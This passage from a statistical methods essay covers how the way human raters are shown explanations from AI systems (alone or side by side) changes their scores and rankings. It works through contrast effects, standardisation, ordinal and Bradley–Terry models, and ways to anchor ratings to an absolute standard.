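Varying the companions also works, even if nobody rates an explanation alone. Let some raters see A beside B (worth 3.8) and others see A beside C (worth 2.8), and let A be worth 4.0:

| Pair | Score of A | Score of the other explanation |
|---|---|---|
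| A and B | 4.06 | 3.74 |
| A and C | 4.36 | 2.44 |

A's score differs by 0.30 between its pairings with B and C, which is c times the real gap between B and C. The scores of B and C, each rated beside A, differ by 1.30, which is (1 + c) times the same gap. Subtracting 0.30 from 1.30 gives a real gap of 1.00, so c is 0.30.

If side-by-side presentation lowers every score by half a point, the varied pairs can't reveal it, because all their ratings are made side by side. The separate group can, but the calculation above assumes that people who see one explanation don't compare it with anything. If they compare it with a remembered standard as strongly as they would with a second explanation, the gap between explanations rated alone is (1 + c) times the real gap. The figures of 0.20 and 0.32 then give a c of 1.5 and a real gap of only 0.08.

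The formula can also be the wrong one. In the invented scores for the two reasons about vitamin C, A leads by 0.2 when the reasons are rated separately and trails by 1.2 when they are rated side by side. Solving for c gives −3.5, which would mean that each score moved three and a half times the distance to its companion's quality. No rater behaves like that, so the result suggests that raters attended to different qualities in the two layouts, or learned something from the comparison, and that the model needs a separate quality for each system in each layout.

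### How uncertain the estimate is

The estimate of c depends on the ratio of two gaps, and a ratio is very unstable when the number at the bottom is small. The table assumes that individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and are unrelated to each other. The intervals come from Fieller's method, which allows for uncertainty in both gaps:

| Scores per system in each layout | Gap alone | Gap together | Standard error of each gap | 95% interval for c = 0.3 |
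|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.11 | −0.29 upwards, with no upper limit |
| 640 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.06 | −0.06 to 1.35 |
| 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| 160 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.56 |

(In the first row, the method also admits values below −8, which make no sense.)

The plan for two fact-checking systems would collect 160 scores per system in each layout. That is enough to detect a half-point change in A's lead, but it would barely narrow the range of plausible values for c when the systems are this close. The gap between them when rated alone might be zero, in which case the data would set no upper limit on c.

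Real ratings are probably somewhat noisier than those assumed in the table. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* estimated the variation in several large datasets. In its more variable setting, converted to a five-point scale, the residual standard deviation is 1.04, and the effect of the system varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.56. If A's lead varied that much across 40 claims, the standard error of each gap in the first row would rise from 0.11 to 0.14.

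The last row shows that explanations five times as far apart in quality give the same precision with a twenty-fifth of the scores. Researchers should therefore measure the strength of contrast with explanations of clearly different quality. Using that value to correct the scores of two close systems is riskier, because it assumes that contrast is equally strong when the explanations are close in quality. In some of the essay-marking experiments, the scores of average essays shifted more than those of very good or very poor ones.

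### Testing for an order reversal

To test whether the layout changed the comparison, a researcher can leave c out of the model and include an interaction between system and layout. The interaction is simply the change in A's lead. With the vitamin C figures and 160 scores per system in each layout, the results would be:

| | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
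| A's lead alone | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.8 |
| A's lead side by side | −1.2 | 0.11 | −10.7 |
| Change in the lead (interaction) | −1.4 | 0.16 | −8.9 |

The evidence for an interaction is very strong and the estimated lead changes sign, but these data do not establish that the order reversed. When raters saw one reason at a time, A's lead was less than two standard errors from zero, so B may have been level with A or slightly ahead even then. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 0.2, a study would need about 390 separate scores per system. Claiming a reversal requires both leads to pass their tests, so the tests do not need the stricter threshold that researchers use when passing any one of several tests would be enough.

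An interaction in which one system stays ahead is also easier to explain away. A gap that widens from 0.20 to 0.32 can come from contrast between the systems or from a rater using more of the scale.

Lines that cross on a graph are not always evidence of a reversal either. Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, asked students how satisfied they would be with various waiting times for feedback on their work. A wait of 23 days was the second shortest in one list and the fifth shortest in another, while 49 days was the tenth shortest in the first list and the seventh in the second. Students were less dissatisfied with 23 days in the first list than in the second, and more dissatisfied with 49 days. The effect of the list therefore changed direction between the two waits, and the interaction was highly significant,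 but students were still less satisfied with the longer wait in both lists. The order of two AI systems reverses only if the gap between their scores changes sign from one layout to another.

### What standardised scores remove

Evaluators often standardise scores before averaging them. They subtract the rater's average from each score, then divide the result by the rater's standard deviation. If two people rate the same items and one is stricter or uses a narrower part of the scale, standardising makes their scores comparable.

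When they rate different items, it can do harm. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives an example with scores from 0 to 100:

| Scores given by one rater | Standardised value of a 50 |
|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

Even if these raters all judge in the same way, with no context effect, standardising makes a score of 50 look better among weak items and worse among strong ones. Because the procedure treats a strict rater the same as a rater who happened to see poor work, it can create contrast that was not in the ratings.

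Knowles tested how much this matters at WMT, an annual machine translation competition, by deleting the human translations' scores and standardising again. Deleting them doesn't change the other systems' raw averages, so any change in those systems' order comes from the standardisation. The order changed for 4 of 21 language pairs where each task included nearly every system, and for 18 of 25 where tasks consisted of whole documents and a rater saw only some of the systems. Many of these changes were swaps between nearly equal systems. But in a second simulation, Knowles lowered the human translations' scores instead of deleting them, and as they fell, one English–German system moved from significantly below another to significantly above it.

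Standardising can also hide a real effect of layout. If everyone scores half a point lower in joint evaluation, each rater's standardised average is still zero, so the drop disappears. If a rater scores only two explanations, the standardised values are always +0.71 and −0.71 unless the scores are tied, whether the original scores were 5 and 1 or 4 and 3. Strictly separate ratings can't be standardised, because each rater scores only one explanation and a single score has no spread.

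Knowles suggests calculating each rater's average score and spread only from a shared calibration set, but warns that people may use the scale differently when the mix of items changes. In a study of layouts, it is safer to analyse the raw scores and include each rater's leniency in the model.

### When averages of whole-number ratings mislead

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) object to averaging ratings on scales such as 1 to 5. Raters may feel that the step from 1 to 2 is larger than the step from 2 to 3, but averaging treats the two steps as equal. Standardising the ratings doesn't fix this, because it rescales every step by the same factor.

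They also prove that average ratings can put two systems in the wrong order even when the steps between ratings feel equal to raters, because rounding to a whole number loses part of each judgement. Suppose raters judge quality from 0 to 5 and round up to the next whole number. All of A's explanations are worth 3.9, while half of B's are worth 3.1 and half 4.1. A's ratings then average 4 and B's average 4.5, although A's explanations are better on average (3.9 against 3.6).

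| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Real average | **3.9** | 3.6 |
| Average rating | 4.0 | **4.5** |
| Average rating if every cut-off rises by 0.2 | **4.0** | 3.5 |

Such a reversal is possible only when the real averages differ by less than one point, which is common among competing systems. The last row, added here, shows how presentation could cause one. If seeing good explanations alongside makes raters demand slightly more for each score, the order of the averages flips, even though raters' impressions of the explanations are unchanged and the shift is the same for both systems. In practice, judgements vary between raters, which blurs the cut-offs and makes errors this large unlikely.

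Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's experiment is weaker than their proof. Ninety crowd workers read stories by a person and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early language model. Averaged ratings confirmed two of the five expected results. When workers instead gave the percentage chance that one writer was better than another, their answers confirmed all five. But only the second question asked for a comparison, so the improvement may have little to do with averaging. Also, in two of the three failures, the averaged ratings differed in the expected direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

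An ordinal model avoids the assumption of equal steps. It estimates where the cut-offs lie, instead of assuming that they are evenly spaced. In the version that Steen and Markert use,

log-odds of a score of k or lower = cut-off for k − (quality + leniency + ease)

If an explanation's quality is 1.0, the cut-off between 3 and 4 is at 0.5, and the rater and claim are average, the log-odds of a rating of 3 or lower are 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. The chance of a 4 or 5 is therefore 62%. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) applied a related model to people's ratings of how important words seemed in explanations that highlight text. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) included interactions in such a model to test whether differences between language models depended on participants' experience of therapy. An interaction between system and layout would similarly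 test whether differences between systems depend on layout.

An ordinal model can't distinguish whether the other explanations shown alongside an explanation change raters' impressions of it or only how they use the scale. For example, lowering the explanation's quality by 0.5 reduces the chance of a 4 or 5 from 62% to 50%, and raising every cut-off by 0.5 has the same effect.

### Fitting range-frequency theory

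Range-frequency theory can replace the simple contrast term. To fit the theory, Brown and colleagues assumed that each response varies around the score it predicts, and found the relative weight of range and rank that made the observed responses most likely. They gave 152 students lists of 11 values for each of three aspects of university life, including waiting times for feedback. They compared the full theory with versions that used only range or only rank. The full theory fitted significantly better for every question and list, although two of the 24 tests only just reached significance.

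They knew the value of each item because it was a number of days, such as 23. The underlying values of explanations are unknown, and a researcher can't estimate both those values and the weight of range relative to rank from one set of scores. Suppose four explanations score 1.00, 2.33, 3.67 and 5.00. Their values are evenly spaced if only range counts, but could be any values in that order if only rank counts. As with the fixed pair, the researcher has to show some of the same explanations in a different set and see how their scores change.

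Even a precise estimate of the weight doesn't show how raters reached their scores. Brown and colleagues point out that a rater who uses only rank could produce an apparent range effect by ranking each item among remembered or imagined values as well as those on the page.

Their second experiment suggests a way to measure such a hidden standard. They asked 171 students how quickly they thought other universities return work, from the fastest to the slowest. A tenth of the students thought the typical wait elsewhere was nine days or less, and another tenth thought it was 40 days or more. Students' satisfaction was predicted by where they believed their own wait ranked among the others, and the wait itself was not a significant predictor once the model included that rank. The experiment did not assign these beliefs at random, so dissatisfied students may have assumed that others had shorter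 waits. Still, researchers could ask people who rate a single explanation how detailed they expect such explanations to be, and include the answer in the model.

### Models of choices between explanations

When raters choose instead of scoring, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how often one beats the other:

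log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and A is stronger by 0.41. If B beats C 60% of the time, the differences in strength add, so A should beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69% of the time. An observed rate far from 69% would suggest that one strength per item is not enough.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) lists extensions of the Bradley-Terry model for ties, order effects and features of the items or raters. An order effect works like the home advantage that *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes for baseball. Suppose raters choose A over B 65% of the time when A comes first and 55% when it comes second. The log-odds of choosing A are then 0.62 and 0.20. Their average, 0.41, is how much stronger A is than B, and half their difference, 0.21, is the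 advantage of coming first.

None of this accounts for how the other items shown affect raters' choices. When extended to larger sets, the model assumes that adding a third item does not change the odds between the first two. Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B, and the researcher adds C, which half of all raters choose. The model predicts 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% for C, which keeps the odds between A and B at three to two. But if C is another short, fluent reason much like A, it may draw most of its support from A. If C drew 30% of raters, all of them from A, the result would be 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for C, and B would overtake A although neither had changed.

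Some models drop the assumption. *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items*, which concerns psychological questionnaires, defines a statement's appeal by its place among the others in the set. In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020), an item's value depends on what it is compared with, because different features stand out in different comparisons. A small invented example shows what this allows. Let each choice depend only on the quality on which the two explanations differ most:

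| | Fluency | Completeness | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Raters might prefer system A to B for its fluency, B to C for its completeness, and C to A for its caution. The ordinary model gives each system a single strength score, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. It would therefore estimate all three as about equal and would not show the differences behind the preferences.

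A context-dependent model needs more data than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because it has more to estimate. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* warns that even the ordinary model becomes unstable when few pairs connect the items. With only two systems, there is a single win rate, and no model of choices can estimate a context effect from it.

### Giving choices a zero point

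Bradley–Terry strengths rank the systems but don't show whether any of them is good. The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding 5 to every strength leaves every predicted choice the same. A system could win 90% of its comparisons because it is excellent or because its rivals are poor. Knowles makes the same criticism of the rankings that WMT used until 2016. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that a system that wins more than half of its comparisons may still be the worse one to use if it occasionally fails catastrophically.

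A reference item can set the zero point of the scale. Suppose experts agree that a certain kind of explanation is just good enough to use, and the researcher includes examples of it among the pairs and sets its strength to 0. If A beats the reference 70% of the time, A has a strength of 0.85 and is better than adequate. The reference has to win some comparisons, because an empty reason that lost every one would be infinitely far below the others and couldn't serve as a useful zero.

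The alternative is a threshold question, such as whether each explanation is good enough to rely on. Head-to-head studies sometimes include a "neither" option for a similar purpose. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, but only 40% of raters call A good enough. A is then 0.41 below the threshold and B is 0.81 below it, so the model predicts that 31% of raters will accept B. If the observed share is close to 31%, choices and threshold answers can be placed on one scale, and A is better than B, though most raters find neither good enough.

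A yes-or-no answer about whether an explanation is adequate is still an absolute rating on a two-point scale, so a strong explanation shown beside an adequate one may make it look inadequate. Researchers can test for this by asking the same question of a separate group in which each person sees only one explanation.
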